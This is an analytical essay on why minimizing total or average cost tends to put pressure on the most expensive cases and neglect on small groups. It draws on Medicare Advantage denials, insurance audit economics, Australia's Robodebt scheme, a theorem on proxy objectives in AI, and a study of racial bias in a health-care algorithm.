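# Why minimizing total cost can concentrate harm on the most expensive cases

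## What is being minimized, and which cases are expensive

Insurers, delivery companies and engineers who train machine-learning models often choose the option with the lowest total or average cost across all their cases. Critics claim that this method concentrates harm because the savings come mostly from the few most expensive cases, and the people in those cases bear the losses.

Suppose a 78-year-old woman is in an American hospital after a fall, with a head injury and lungs that still need daily treatment. Her doctors want to move her to a long-term care hospital, which treats patients who have several serious conditions at once and stay more than 25 days on average. In 2023 the US government's own insurance program paid an average of $43,000 for such a stay, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), an analysis from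 a health policy research group. The woman has a private insurer, which must say beforehand whether it will pay. It could agree, or it could refuse and suggest a skilled nursing facility, where the average stay cost the government $16,000. If the insurer pays similar prices, refusing saves it about $27,000. That figure doesn't include the effect on the woman, who might recover just as well in the nursing facility or might end up back in intensive care.

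### Who pays, and who can refuse

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays hospitals and doctors for each service and mostly checks the bills afterwards. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative, the government pays an insurer a fixed amount per member to provide the Medicare benefits. By February 2026 these plans covered 35.5 million people, 55% of those eligible, according to *Medicare Advantage* (2026), a set of statistics from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. The government paid the plans an estimated $537 billion in 2025.

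Capitation is a fixed payment per person, regardless of what that person's care costs. In Medicare Advantage, the payment is higher for members whose age and recorded diagnoses predict higher costs (risk adjustment), but it does not rise when a member enters a long-term care hospital, so the plan pays for the stay. Payment per service creates the opposite incentive, because a hospital that earns money from each stay has a reason to recommend one.

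The insurer's main tool is prior authorization, which requires doctors to get approval before treatment if they want the insurer to pay. Traditional Medicare rarely uses it. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024, and KFF notes that plans apply the requirement most often to high-cost services. Its stated purposes are to cut unnecessary or low-value care and to restrain costs. If the insurer refuses, the patient must pay for the treatment herself or go without it.

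She can appeal. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) sets out the five levels. The plan first reconsiders its own decision. If it refuses again or misses the deadline, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer under contract to the government. The remaining levels are a federal hearings office, an appeals council and finally a judge. Members appealed only 11.5% of denials in 2024, according to a KFF figure that the Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) cites.

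The overturn rate, the share of appealed denials that end in a reversal, therefore describes a small, self-selected group. It is also a weak measure of error because some reversals will be tactical rather than admissions of a mistake. Losing before the independent reviewer lowers a plan's public quality rating, so a plan may prefer to reverse a denial before the case gets that far, as KFF points out.

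### The objective

Written out, the total that a cost minimizer works on is

C(d) = c₁(d) + c₂(d) + … + cₙ(d)

Here d is the decision or rule being considered (a policy for approving hospital stays, a set of delivery routes, the settings of a model), n is the number of cases, and cᵢ(d) is what case i costs if the operator adopts d. A cost-minimizing objective scores each d by its total cost C(d), or by the average C(d)/n, and ranks the lowest first. The score doesn't account for how the cost is distributed across people, or for side effects on the person in case i unless the designer has included them in cᵢ. Two rules with the same total get the same score, even if one reduces the cost of every case slightly and the other takes the whole saving from a single case.

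For a fixed set of cases, total and average give the same ranking. They come apart once the operator can influence who is in the set. Losing any customer lowers the total cost, while only losing a customer who costs more than the mean lowers the average. (A real insurer would lose the customer's payment as well, so what matters to it is cost net of payment.)

No insurer runs on this formula alone. A Medicare Advantage plan must cover what traditional Medicare covers, except hospice care, and it has members who can leave and regulators who rate it. In practice it minimizes cost within limits, and how much those limits constrain it is an empirical question. There is some direct evidence that savings were at least one of the criteria insurers used. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the insurer CVS tested a version of a predictive model for hospital admissions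 built to "Maximize Approvals", and found that it jeopardized profits by approving too many cases that the company thought it should deny. UnitedHealthcare considered a model for approving requests automatically. Its weighted factors included a service's existing denial rate, its potential for fraud and waste, and the money that automatic approval would save on human reviewers. The cost in question was therefore the cost of care at CVS and the cost of reviewing requests at UnitedHealthcare.

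The majority party's staff wrote that report and chose their examples from more than 280,000 pages of company documents. The report is good evidence that these companies tracked savings when they judged their tools, but much weaker evidence of how often savings determined the decision in an individual case.

### How uneven health spending is

The expensive tail is the small share of cases that accounts for a large share of total cost. In US health care, spending is highly concentrated in this tail. The latest official breakdown, *Concentration of Healthcare Expenditures and Selected Characteristics of People with High Expenses* (Hernandez-Viver and Mitchell, 2025), uses a national household survey for 2022 and counts payments from all sources, including patients themselves.

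| People ranked by spending, 2022 | Share of all spending | Average per person | Spending needed to be in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costliest 1% | 21.7% | $147,071 | $80,990 or more |
| Costliest 5% | 49.7% | $67,321 | $30,206 or more |
| Costliest 10% | 65.9% | $44,595 | $16,202 or more |
| Cheapest 50% | 2.8% | $374 | less than $1,361 |

The costliest 5% includes the costliest 1%. Average spending across everyone was $6,765, about five times the median.

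In a group of 1,000 people whose spending follows the national pattern, the ten costliest account for about $1.47 million a year and the 500 cheapest for about $187,000. An insurer that stopped paying for those 500 people entirely would save no more than if it cut the bills of the ten costliest by 13%. The single refusal in the opening example saves $27,000, about as much as a year of care costs for 72 people in the cheaper half.

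The costliest 1% of people accounted for between 20.7% and 24.2% of spending each year from 2018 to 2022, so the pattern was stable even through the pandemic. In KFF's *How Do Health Expenditures Vary Across the Population?* (2026), which uses 2023 data from the same survey, the costliest 5% again accounted for nearly half of spending, averaging $72,918 each. Spending is even more concentrated among people with employer insurance, where 5% of enrollees account for 57% of the total, according to the Employee Benefit Research Institute's *A Small Number of Workers Account for Most Health Costs*.

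The survey leaves out people living in institutions such as nursing homes, so it misses some of the sickest patients. It also ranks people by their costs in a single year, but health changes over a lifetime, and one bad fall can move someone from the cheapest half to the costliest 1%. Some people are among the costliest only briefly, and many who now benefit from low premiums will at some point be expensive cases themselves.

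Health spending is also unusually well measured. Nothing guarantees that delivery miles or prediction errors have the same shape.

### Three ways for a case to be expensive

A case can be expensive because the operator receives a large bill for it, as with a long-term hospital stay. The money buys care for the patient, so the direct way to cut the cost is to give her less care or a cheaper substitute.

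A case can be expensive to reach or serve. A parcel for a farm at the end of a long road costs more to deliver than the same parcel in town, and the farmer gets nothing extra for the money. The company can cut that cost by delivering more slowly or less often, adding a surcharge, or not serving the farm at all. If the law requires the company to visit every address, it can't stop serving the farm, but it may still be able to use the other options.

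A case can also be hard for a model to fit. Engineers usually fit a model by average-loss training (textbooks call it empirical risk minimization), which means choosing the settings that give the smallest mean error over all the examples. Suppose a music service trains its recommender this way, and one listener's taste resembles nobody else's. The model's guesses about him will often be far off, and each bad guess adds to the total, which here measures error rather than money. The insurer's cost rises when the patient receives more, but the model's error rises when the listener is served worse, so reducing his error helps him. He is harmed when training leaves his error high because better guesses about common tastes lower the mean faster.

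So the insurance patient has to worry about pressure and the unusual listener about neglect. The farmer may meet either.

Unusual users may not account for much of a recommender's total error. If 1% of users have errors five times as large as everyone else's, they contribute only about 5% of the total, whereas the costliest 1% of people account for 21.7% of health spending. An argument that relies on the worst cases making up a large share of the total works for hospital bills but may fail for recommenders, where the problem could be that unusual users contribute too little.

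### Cost, need and harm

Harm here means the loss to the person affected, not any cost to whoever runs the optimizer. Need means how much a person stands to gain from the service. Neither necessarily rises or falls with cost.

In health care, cost rises with need up to a point. Hernandez-Viver and Mitchell found that 75.1% of adults in the costliest 5% had at least two of a list of common chronic conditions, such as heart disease, diabetes and asthma, compared with 22.9% in the lower-spending half of the population. But about half of the adults in that lower-spending half had at least one condition on the list, so low spending does not prove good health. Spending data also omit need that goes untreated. KFF's *Health Costs* reports that about one adult in six delayed care or went without it in 2024 because of cost. According to BenefitsPRO's *Nearly half of all health spending in US comes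 from 5%* (2026), roughly 14% of Americans had no health spending in 2023. Most of them may have been well, but the spending figures do not distinguish them from people who needed a doctor and stayed away. Spending can also overstate need, since an unnecessary hospital admission adds its full cost to the total.

Refusing a cheap inhaler can harm a patient more than refusing a costly scan. Some harm also comes from the review process, whatever the final decision. KFF reports that initial refusals of care after a hospital stay delayed that care by five to six days on average. Many members owe a daily charge for each hospital day they spend waiting, which the plan's cost total doesn't include.

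A high refusal rate for expensive care shows where the pressure to cut costs falls. To show that minimizing cost concentrates harm, we also need evidence that the people refused needed the care and that the substitute left them worse off.

### Three positions

According to the form view, the sum itself causes the problem, even if every cost is accurate. The largest reductions can be made in the largest items, or neglecting a small group adds the smallest penalty.

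The counting view is that adding up costs is fine but the total includes the wrong things, since it counts the insurer's bills and leaves out the patient's losses.

On the waste view, the pressure mostly removes spending that did patients little good, and it falls on expensive cases because they account for much of that spending. Insurers lean toward this view. In Fierce Healthcare's *OIG*, a news article on federal findings about denials, a spokesperson for the insurers' association AHIP objected that the findings ignored wide variations in the cost and quality of care after hospital stays.

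The counting view and the form view disagree about what would happen if someone could price every patient's loss correctly and add it to the total. On the counting view, this would solve the problem, because a refusal would then lower the total only if it saved more than the patient lost. A defender of the form view would answer that small savings for thousands of members could still outweigh a ruinous loss to one. Claims data cannot settle whether that is acceptable, because it is a moral question.

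The waste view differs from both on a factual question, which is how many of the people who got the cheaper option needed the more expensive one. Some of them did. *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), treats the successful appeals as a sign that plans had at first denied some members medically necessary care. A defender of the waste view can accept that and still be right about most refusals, so the dispute is about what share of the people refused the more expensive option needed it.

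## The case that the pressure comes from the objective itself

Defenders of the view that the pressure comes from the objective itself say that the harm would fall mainly on a few people even if every cost in an insurer's total were accurate and nobody at the company wished patients ill. They can point to four mechanisms. Large bills offer the largest savings. Contesting a case costs roughly the same whatever its size, so only large cases are worth contesting. A few people have little effect on an average, so small gains to many can outweigh a large loss to those few. And people often leave a company that treats them badly, which lowers its recorded costs.

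Large bills and the fixed cost of reviewing a case both lead a company to target its most expensive cases. Judging results by an average leads it to neglect people who are hard to serve. Either can lead people to leave, which makes the results look better than they are.

### Large bills offer large savings

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims: 900 for $300 each, 90 for $3,000 each and 10 for $50,000 each. They total $1,040,000, and the ten largest make up 48% of that. (This is more lopsided than US health spending.) Suppose also that contesting a claim, by refusing it or bargaining over it, saves the insurer 20% of the claim's value on average.

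If contesting cost nothing, the insurer would contest all 1,000 claims and save $208,000. It would pay $10,000 less on each of the ten largest claims and $60 less on each of the 900 smallest. The ten largest would produce 48% of the savings because they account for 48% of the spending, even if nobody singled them out.

Proportional savings explain which claims save a company the most money, but not why it would leave any claim uncontested. If contesting a claim cost nothing, the company would contest every $300 claim too. When staff time is limited, it has to choose which claims to contest. A manager with time to negotiate ten claims can save $100,000 on the ten largest or $600 on ten of the smallest.

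### Why a fixed cost of scrutiny shields small claims

In practice someone has to read the file, request the records and answer the appeal. Let k be the cost of contesting one claim, x the size of the claim and s the share of it that a contest saves on average. Contesting pays when

s · x > k, or equivalently x > k/s

With k = $200 and s = 20%, the threshold is $1,000. The insurer does not contest the 900 small claims, because it would spend $200 on each to save $60. It nets $400 on each of the 90 middle claims and $9,800 on each of the ten largest, for a total of $134,000. The ten largest now account for 73% of the net savings, up from 48% when contests were free.

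A staff shortage has much the same effect as a high k. If reviewers can handle only 100 claims, they will start with the largest and stop at $3,000.

The rule also makes it worth contesting larger claims on weaker grounds. At k = $200, a contest has to save 67% of a $300 claim to break even, but only 6.7% of a $3,000 claim and 0.4% of a $50,000 claim. An insurer that won one of 200 contests over $50,000 claims outright and saved nothing on the other 199 would still come out ahead, as long as losing cost it nothing extra. This is probably the best argument for the form view.

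Companies count the cost of scrutiny, as UnitedHealthcare did when it considered automatic approvals. The US government also publishes a threshold based on this kind of cost. Medicare sometimes pays for an injured person's treatment before a liability insurer accepts responsibility, and it can reclaim the money if the person later receives a settlement. A 2012 law requires the agency that runs Medicare to set a minimum settlement size for these claims each year, so that it doesn't spend more on collecting than it recovers.

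The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Annual Report on The Strengthening Medicare and Repaying Taxpayers Act* (2024) shows that the agency's contractor spent $53.9 million and sent 159,231 demand letters, or about $339 per case. The average demand was $332 for liability settlements of $300 to $500, slightly less than the cost of collecting it, and $462 for settlements of $500 to $750. The agency does not seek repayment from most injury settlements of $750 or less, and in *Recovery Thresholds for Certain Liability Insurance, No-Fault Insurance, and Workers' Compensation Settlements* (2025) it kept that threshold "until further notice".

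A strict break-even rule would put the threshold nearer $500, but only 195 liability demands fell in the $500 to $750 band, so the difference comes to about $24,000. The agency's reason for letting people with small settlements keep the money matters more here. It judges that collecting would cost too much, not that they need the money more or that Medicare's claim is weaker. If better software cut the cost per case to $100, even settlements of $300 or less, where the average demand was $129, would be worth pursuing.

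### What economists found about checking claims

Economists call the underlying problem costly state verification. One party knows what happened, and the other can find out only by paying. Townsend (1979) modeled it in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* with two people, one who faces a random loss that only he can see and another who insures him. They agree in advance on the premium, which losses to verify, and what the insurer will pay. The insurer can't tell unverified losses apart, so he must treat them alike. Townsend showed that if verification has a fixed cost and the insurer is indifferent to risk, then under some further conditions the best contract verifies every loss above a threshold and none below it.

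Townsend's contract also has a threshold, but the customer bears losses below it himself, as he does under an ordinary deductible. In the 1,000-claim example, the insurer pays small claims without checking them.

Verification also helps the customer in this model, because it lets him prove a large loss and get paid for it. In Townsend's example, verification costs a fixed fraction of the payment. Insurance disappears as that fraction approaches one. When verification is free, the parties verify every loss and the customer is fully insured. Making verification cheaper therefore extends it to smaller losses, as the k/s rule implies, and leaves the customer better off, so scrutiny is not harmful in itself.

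Townsend also found that checking some claims at random can work better than the threshold, because the threat of a check keeps people honest while avoiding the expense of checking most claims. He conjectured, but did not prove, that claims for larger losses would still be more likely to be checked.

Insurers usually choose which claims to audit by looking for warning signs, however, rather than by drawing lots. *Optimal Auditing with Scoring* (Dionne, Giuliano and Picard, 2009) models an insurer that sees a set of fraud indicators on each claim before deciding whether to investigate. Every claim in the model is for the same amount, so the threshold applies to suspicion instead of size. An audit pays for itself when the probability of fraud times the value of the claim exceeds the cost of the audit. This is the k/s rule again, with the probability of fraud in place of s.

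Researchers calibrated a fraud-audit model on theft and collision claims at a large European car insurer, where an audit cost €280 and the average claim was €1,284. An audit therefore breaks even when the chance of fraud is about 22%. Only about 8% of claims were fraudulent, so auditing every claim would lose money. The cheapest policy audited 9.23% of claims and caught 67% of the fraudulent ones. It also audited 4% of honest claims, and because honest claims are far more common, about 42% of the people audited had done nothing wrong. On the insurer's 500,000 claims, that would be more than 19,000 customers. The insurer's total cost includes €280 for each of these mistaken audits but nothing for the trouble they cause the customer.

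Dionne and colleagues also showed that the best policy can include audits that lose money. If customers know that the insurer investigates weakly suspicious claims, fewer of them will try a false one. An insurer that thinks ahead therefore scrutinizes more claims than the break-even rule suggests. (The calibrated figures leave deterrence out, and the best audit rate rises when it is included.)

When claims differ in size, the decision to audit depends on both the chance of fraud and the amount claimed. At €280 per audit, a claim for €12,840 is worth auditing if the chance of fraud is just 2.2%, a tenth of the level that would justify auditing the average claim. So an honest person with a large claim is more likely to be audited than an honest person with a small one.

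However, the largest claims don't necessarily attract the most scrutiny. *The Impact of Auditing Strategies on Insurers' Profitability* (2016) reports simulations in which the insurer and its customers can change their behavior over several periods. With a constant cost per audit, the insurer did best by verifying claims of middling value. The simple rule more reliably predicts who escapes scrutiny (people with small claims) than who gets the most.

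### How small gains outvote a large loss

The insurer in these examples gains directly from what a claimant loses, but averaging can hurt people even when the operator gains nothing from their loss.

Suppose a delivery company with 1,000 customers compares two timetables by average waiting time. The new timetable saves 990 customers ten minutes each and makes the other ten wait 15 hours longer each. It saves 9,900 minutes in total and adds 9,000, so the average wait falls by 0.9 minutes and the company adopts the new timetable.

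More generally, let p be the share of people who lose, L the loss to each of them and g the gain to everyone else. The average improves whenever

L < g · (1 − p)/p

An average can improve even when some people lose, and the fewer they are, the more each of them can lose. If 1% of people lose, the average improves as long as each loses less than 99 times what each of the others gains. If 0.1% lose, the limit is 999 times.

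The company has no reason to want the ten customers to wait, and it would shorten their wait if it could do so for free. Engineers whose model fits common tastes well and unusual ones badly would improve the fit for unusual tastes on the same terms. Attack and neglect therefore call for different remedies. A customer at the end of a long road needs more attention from the company, whereas a patient with a $50,000 claim would be better off with less from her insurer.

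The theory can predict either attack or neglect, but what the operator counts as a cost determines in advance which one it predicts, rather than fitting any outcome after the fact. It predicts pressure on the most expensive people if the operator counts money spent on them, and neglect of small groups if the operator counts delay or error. Some companies count both. A courier that adds up fuel and waiting time has one reason to cut its service to a remote farm and another to improve it, and its choice depends on how many dollars it assigns to an hour of waiting.

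An average gives a small group some protection. If the ten customers had to wait 17 hours longer, they would lose 10,200 minutes in total and the company would reject the timetable. Engineers can strengthen this protection by squaring each error before averaging, which makes large errors count much more. Neglect is therefore most likely when the group is tiny or its losses are moderate.

### People who leave improve the average

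Suppose each of the 1,000 claims in the earlier example belongs to a different member of one health plan, so the average cost is $1,040 per member. Two of the ten members with $50,000 claims then give up after long disputes and join another plan, which pays for their treatment. The average for the remaining 998 members falls 9.4%, to $942, although nobody's treatment has become cheaper.

The plan also loses the payments it received for those two members. If those payments matched their expected costs, the plan has no reason to want them to leave. If it received a flat payment, it gains far more from losing them than it could from handling small claims more efficiently.

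Managers may benefit from this without intending it. A company might try two complaints procedures, compare the average cost of its members a year later, and keep the cheaper one. If one procedure is so exhausting that sick members leave, the average cost under it could be lower for that reason alone. Much the same can happen with a music recommender. If listeners with unusual tastes get poor suggestions and stop using the service, they contribute less data to the next version, and its average error looks lower.

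Departures also make the other mechanisms harder to detect, because a survey of current members omits the people who had the most reason to complain. But their effect on average cost depends on who leaves. Healthy members may find it easier to switch than people in the middle of treatment, and if mostly healthy members get annoyed and leave, the average cost rises.

### What happens when scrutiny becomes cheap

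If the fixed cost of contesting a claim protects small claims, lowering that cost weakens the protection. Suppose the insurer automates most of its review, so that contesting a claim costs $5 instead of $200 and still saves 20% of the claim on average. The threshold falls from $1,000 to $25, and the insurer contests almost every claim.

| Claims | Total value | Net savings at k = $200 | Share | Net savings at k = $5 | Share |
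|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 of $300 | $270,000 | $0 (not contested) | 0% | $49,500 | 24% |
| 90 of $3,000 | $270,000 | $36,000 | 27% | $53,550 | 26% |
| 10 of $50,000 | $500,000 | $98,000 | 73% | $99,950 | 49% |
| All 1,000 | $1,040,000 | $134,000 | 100% | $203,000 | 100% |

Automation adds $69,000 to the insurer's net savings. Of that, $49,500 comes from the 900 small claims and only $1,950 from the ten largest, which the insurer was already contesting. The number of people who face a contest rises from 100 to 1,000. So the form view predicts that automation will extend the pressure to people with ordinary claims without reducing it for those with the most expensive ones.

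As k falls from $200 to $60, the insurer contests the same 100 claims and keeps more of the savings. Below $60, all 900 small claims become worth contesting at once. Real claims come in many sizes, so the change would be more gradual, but a company could still automate for years before most of its customers noticed a change.

Australia provides a large-scale test. Its Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, compared the income recipients reported with tax records. Before 2015, compliance officers reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment, about 20,000 a year. That figure comes from a royal commission report, which barnoldlaw's legal blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length. The department then automated the process in a scheme that became known as Robodebt.

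Internal emails show that officials wanted to reach the unexamined cases. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation into six people involved in the scheme, quotes one from November 2014. The department had found discrepancies for 260,000 people in one financial year but had the staff to review only about 30,000 of the highest-risk cases. The new method would let it "review customers not captured in the high risk pool", while the highest-risk reviews would continue. A draft proposal the following month was for 866,857 reviews covering three years of records.

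By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the files it had previously reviewed in a year. GovNews' *#RoboDebt's failures*, an article for public-sector managers about the ombudsman's 2017 investigation, puts the department's plan for 2016–17 at 783,000 interventions. It also reports that the department had left the other discrepancies alone because of the cost of investigating them by hand. The Australian Government's response to the royal commission cites 681,292 reviews in the version of the program that ran from early 2017.

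The pattern fits the prediction well. When reviews were expensive, the department concentrated on the cases with the most money at stake. The royal commission thought these had probably already yielded most of the recoverable overpayments. Once reviews became cheap, the department moved on to everyone else, expecting gross savings of A$1.1 billion from the 866,857 reviews, or about A$1,270 each.

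But Robodebt is weaker evidence that cheap scrutiny causes harm, because the department changed its method as well as its costs. Officers had previously checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for payment records. Under Robodebt, if a recipient didn't respond or couldn't explain the discrepancy, the software spread the income the employer had reported evenly over the fortnights in the period and treated any benefit paid above what the rules allowed for that income as a debt. Many recipients had irregular work, so the debts were often wrong. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The Solicitor-General advised in 2019 that aspects of the averaging broke social security law, and the government later repaid the money.

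Some of the saving came from shifting work to recipients, who had to find evidence of what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. The department's cost per case fell, but the total work in a review, including the recipient's, may not have fallen much or at all.

### Where the argument fails

The k/s rule assumes that savings grow with the size of the claim, but some don't. Suppose each contest corrects a $150 billing error, whether the claim is for $300 or $50,000. If a contest costs k = $200, the insurer contests nothing. At k = $5 it contests everything, and the 900 small claims account for 90% of the savings. Large claims may also be so well documented that there is little to dispute, though contesting a $50,000 claim needs to save only 0.4% of it to cover a $200 cost.

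People with expensive claims may also fight back harder. *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud* (Picard, 2025) describes a second branch of the economics of fraud, costly state falsification, in which policyholders spend resources to keep the insurer from detecting a false claim. Honest people can also spend money on their claims, by hiring a lawyer or getting a second medical opinion, and someone with $50,000 at stake has more reason to do so than someone with $300. If each dispute over a $50,000 claim cost the insurer more than $10,000 in legal fees, the insurer would leave those claims alone and turn to the 90 in the middle.

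However, resistance protects the most expensive claims only if it rises faster than the size of the claim. Suppose it rises only in proportion, adding 15% of the claim's value to the insurer's $200 cost of contesting it. The threshold above which a claim is worth contesting then rises from $1,000 to $4,000. The insurer stops contesting the middle claims but still contests the ten largest. Serious illness can also make people less able to fight, and few Medicare Advantage members appeal at all.

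The argument also weakens if the insurer adds the patient's full loss to its own costs. A contest that saved $10,000 and cost $200 would then be worthwhile only if the patient lost less than $9,800. The insurer would still contest inflated bills, but it would have much less reason to refuse care that people needed.

It is harder to say whether correct weights would also stop many small gains from outweighing a few large harms. The delivery company's average already included every minute that its ten unlucky customers waited, and the company still chose the timetable that hurt them. Defenders of the counting view can reply that a 15-hour delay is much worse than 90 delays of ten minutes, so a total in minutes understates the harm. But even if the long delay were given more weight, enough small gains would still outweigh it.

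Even if all its assumptions hold, the argument predicts only where pressure will fall, not whether the pressure is wrongful. The insurer could achieve its 20% saving on the ten largest claims by refusing two fraudulent claims and paying the other eight in full, or by paying all ten patients a fifth less than their treatment costs. Both options save $100,000 before the cost of contesting claims, so a cost-minimizing objective scores them the same.

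The same doubt applies to the spread of scrutiny to ordinary cases. According to GovNews, the Australian ombudsman found it "entirely reasonable and appropriate" for the department to ask people to explain discrepancies. The royal commission was more critical, objecting both to making recipients prove what they had earned up to five years earlier and to the debts the department raised when they couldn't.

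## The case that the fault lies in what is counted

On the counting view, adding up costs is harmless if the total contains the right costs. The insurer that refuses the long-term hospital stay in the opening example counts only its own saving of $27,000. If it also counted the patient's loss, worth h dollars, refusing would lower the total only when

h < $27,000

The insurer's mistake here is to leave out a cost that someone else bears, which economists call an externality. An operator can also make the mistake of counting a convenient stand-in for what it cares about, such as spending on a patient's care instead of her need for it. A theorem from AI research shows what can happen to things left out of a total. The best-known evidence on stand-ins comes from a study of software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help.

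### Why omitted goods fall to their minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who wants several things and a machine that pursues only some of them. In its example, the designer of a content recommendation service cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer sets the machine to maximize revenue and engagement quality.

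In the model, the person's utility rises with each of these attributes, and the attributes all compete for limited resources, such as users' attention. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The machine's objective, called the proxy, includes only some of the attributes and rises with each of those.

If the machine settled on a state in which community well-being was still above its minimum, lowering well-being slightly would free resources that the machine could use to raise revenue. The new state would be possible and would score higher on the proxy, so the original state couldn't have had the highest score. The same argument applies to every omitted attribute, so if the machine settles anywhere, it settles where all of them are at their minimum.

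In the example, utility is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose also that none can fall below zero. Utility is highest when each attribute is 5, for a total of 20. A machine that maximizes only revenue plus engagement quality ends up with about 7.1 of each and no diversity or well-being, for a utility of about 14.1.

Whether that is a loss depends on the starting point. If revenue and engagement quality began at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, the total falls from 18 to 14.1. If all four began at 2, the total rises from 8 to 14.1, even though diversity and well-being fall to zero.

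Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition. Roughly, for any chosen level of utility, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. This tends to hold when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less, or uses more resources, than the last. If the condition holds and an attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level.

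Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that the omitted attributes may not be able to fall that far, as in the example that started from 8. The condition also excludes cases where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although a proxy can do damage in those cases too. Neth suggests a simpler test. Maximizing the proxy will eventually do more harm than leaving things alone if some omitted attribute is above its minimum now and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than the present. The starting point worth 18 passes this test, because no state with zero well-being is worth more than 17.3, but the starting point worth 8 fails it. Neither version of the theorem predicts how quickly the damage occurs.

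### The proposed remedies

One remedy is for the machine to hold every attribute the proxy omits at its present level, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain.

The other remedy is for the person to revise the proxy at regular intervals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works if the machine reduces omitted attributes only to raise counted ones, and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. There is no guarantee if the machine might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the first revision. The person should count whichever attributes currently add the most utility for the resources they use, and update the list as the ranking changes. Combining the two remedies can lead to the best possible state if the machine trades off only the most and least valuable attributes at each step and holds the rest fixed.

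Neth points out that someone who could measure every attribute well enough to do this would hardly need a proxy. A more modest policy is to stop optimizing when things get worse, but someone still has to notice, and the damage may appear late or have several possible causes.

### How far this applies to insurers and dispatchers

An insurer's bills don't include the patient's recovery, the days she waits for a decision, or the work her family does when she comes home too early. The theorem implies that a relentless insurer would let each of these deteriorate to the worst level it could get away with. A Medicare Advantage plan can let them deteriorate only so far, because it must cover traditional Medicare's benefits and its members can appeal or leave. A dispatcher who counts fuel and driver hours but not waiting would hold the farmer's parcel until the van was full. If the company promises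 delivery within five days, the wait will drift toward five days.

The assumption that everything competes for the same resources only partly fits these businesses. Good care sometimes saves an insurer money by preventing another hospital stay, so the insurer has a reason to protect the patient's recovery even if it counts only cost. Some spending does patients no good, and cutting it doesn't harm them. Managers also have limited time and may stop looking for savings long before they reach the minimum cost.

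The theorem also doesn't establish who is harmed. An insurer that leaves out recovery does so for all its patients, so the loss could be spread thinly across everyone. To explain why it would fall on the most expensive cases, defenders of the counting view need the form view's point that large bills offer the largest savings. The two views are compatible here, since the form view explains where the pressure falls and the counting view explains why it does damage.

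### When spending stands in for need

Care-management programs give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

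The software used one year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their total medical spending the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the program and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%. The researchers then compared the scores with patients' later costs and with their health, which they measured from diagnoses, laboratory tests and vital signs.

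The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 and White patients' $4,995. But at the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than that of White patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate forecast of spending understated how ill Black patients were. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other obstacles to care, including transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treated Black patients.

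The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model ranked highest.

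| What the model predicted | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

This is close to a clean test of the counting view, because the method stayed the same and predicting illness instead of spending nearly doubled the Black share of the group. It is weaker evidence about refusals of care. The program had a limited number of places, so each patient who gained one displaced another, whereas an insurer can approve as many requests as it likes.

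Total cost may not have been the best choice even for a hospital that wanted to save money. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, these programs work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on things like primary care. Predicting avoidable costs would have been better for saving money and would have selected more Black patients.

Doctors' judgment corrected little of the error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores.

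### The expensive and the needy can be different people

In this case, the harm fell on people whose spending was low for how ill they were, which counts against the assumption that the most expensive patients are the ones most at risk. An insurer looking for large bills to cut would overlook many of these patients, but so would a reformer who protected everyone with bills above $50,000.

The two groups do overlap, but protecting the expensive tail would miss people who never received the care that would have made them expensive.

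### What has changed since 2019

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer then tried an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues described this as a first step and hoped to include the improvements in a later version. The 84% reduction therefore comes from a trial, not from hospitals using the corrected software.

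New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that its Impact Pro algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

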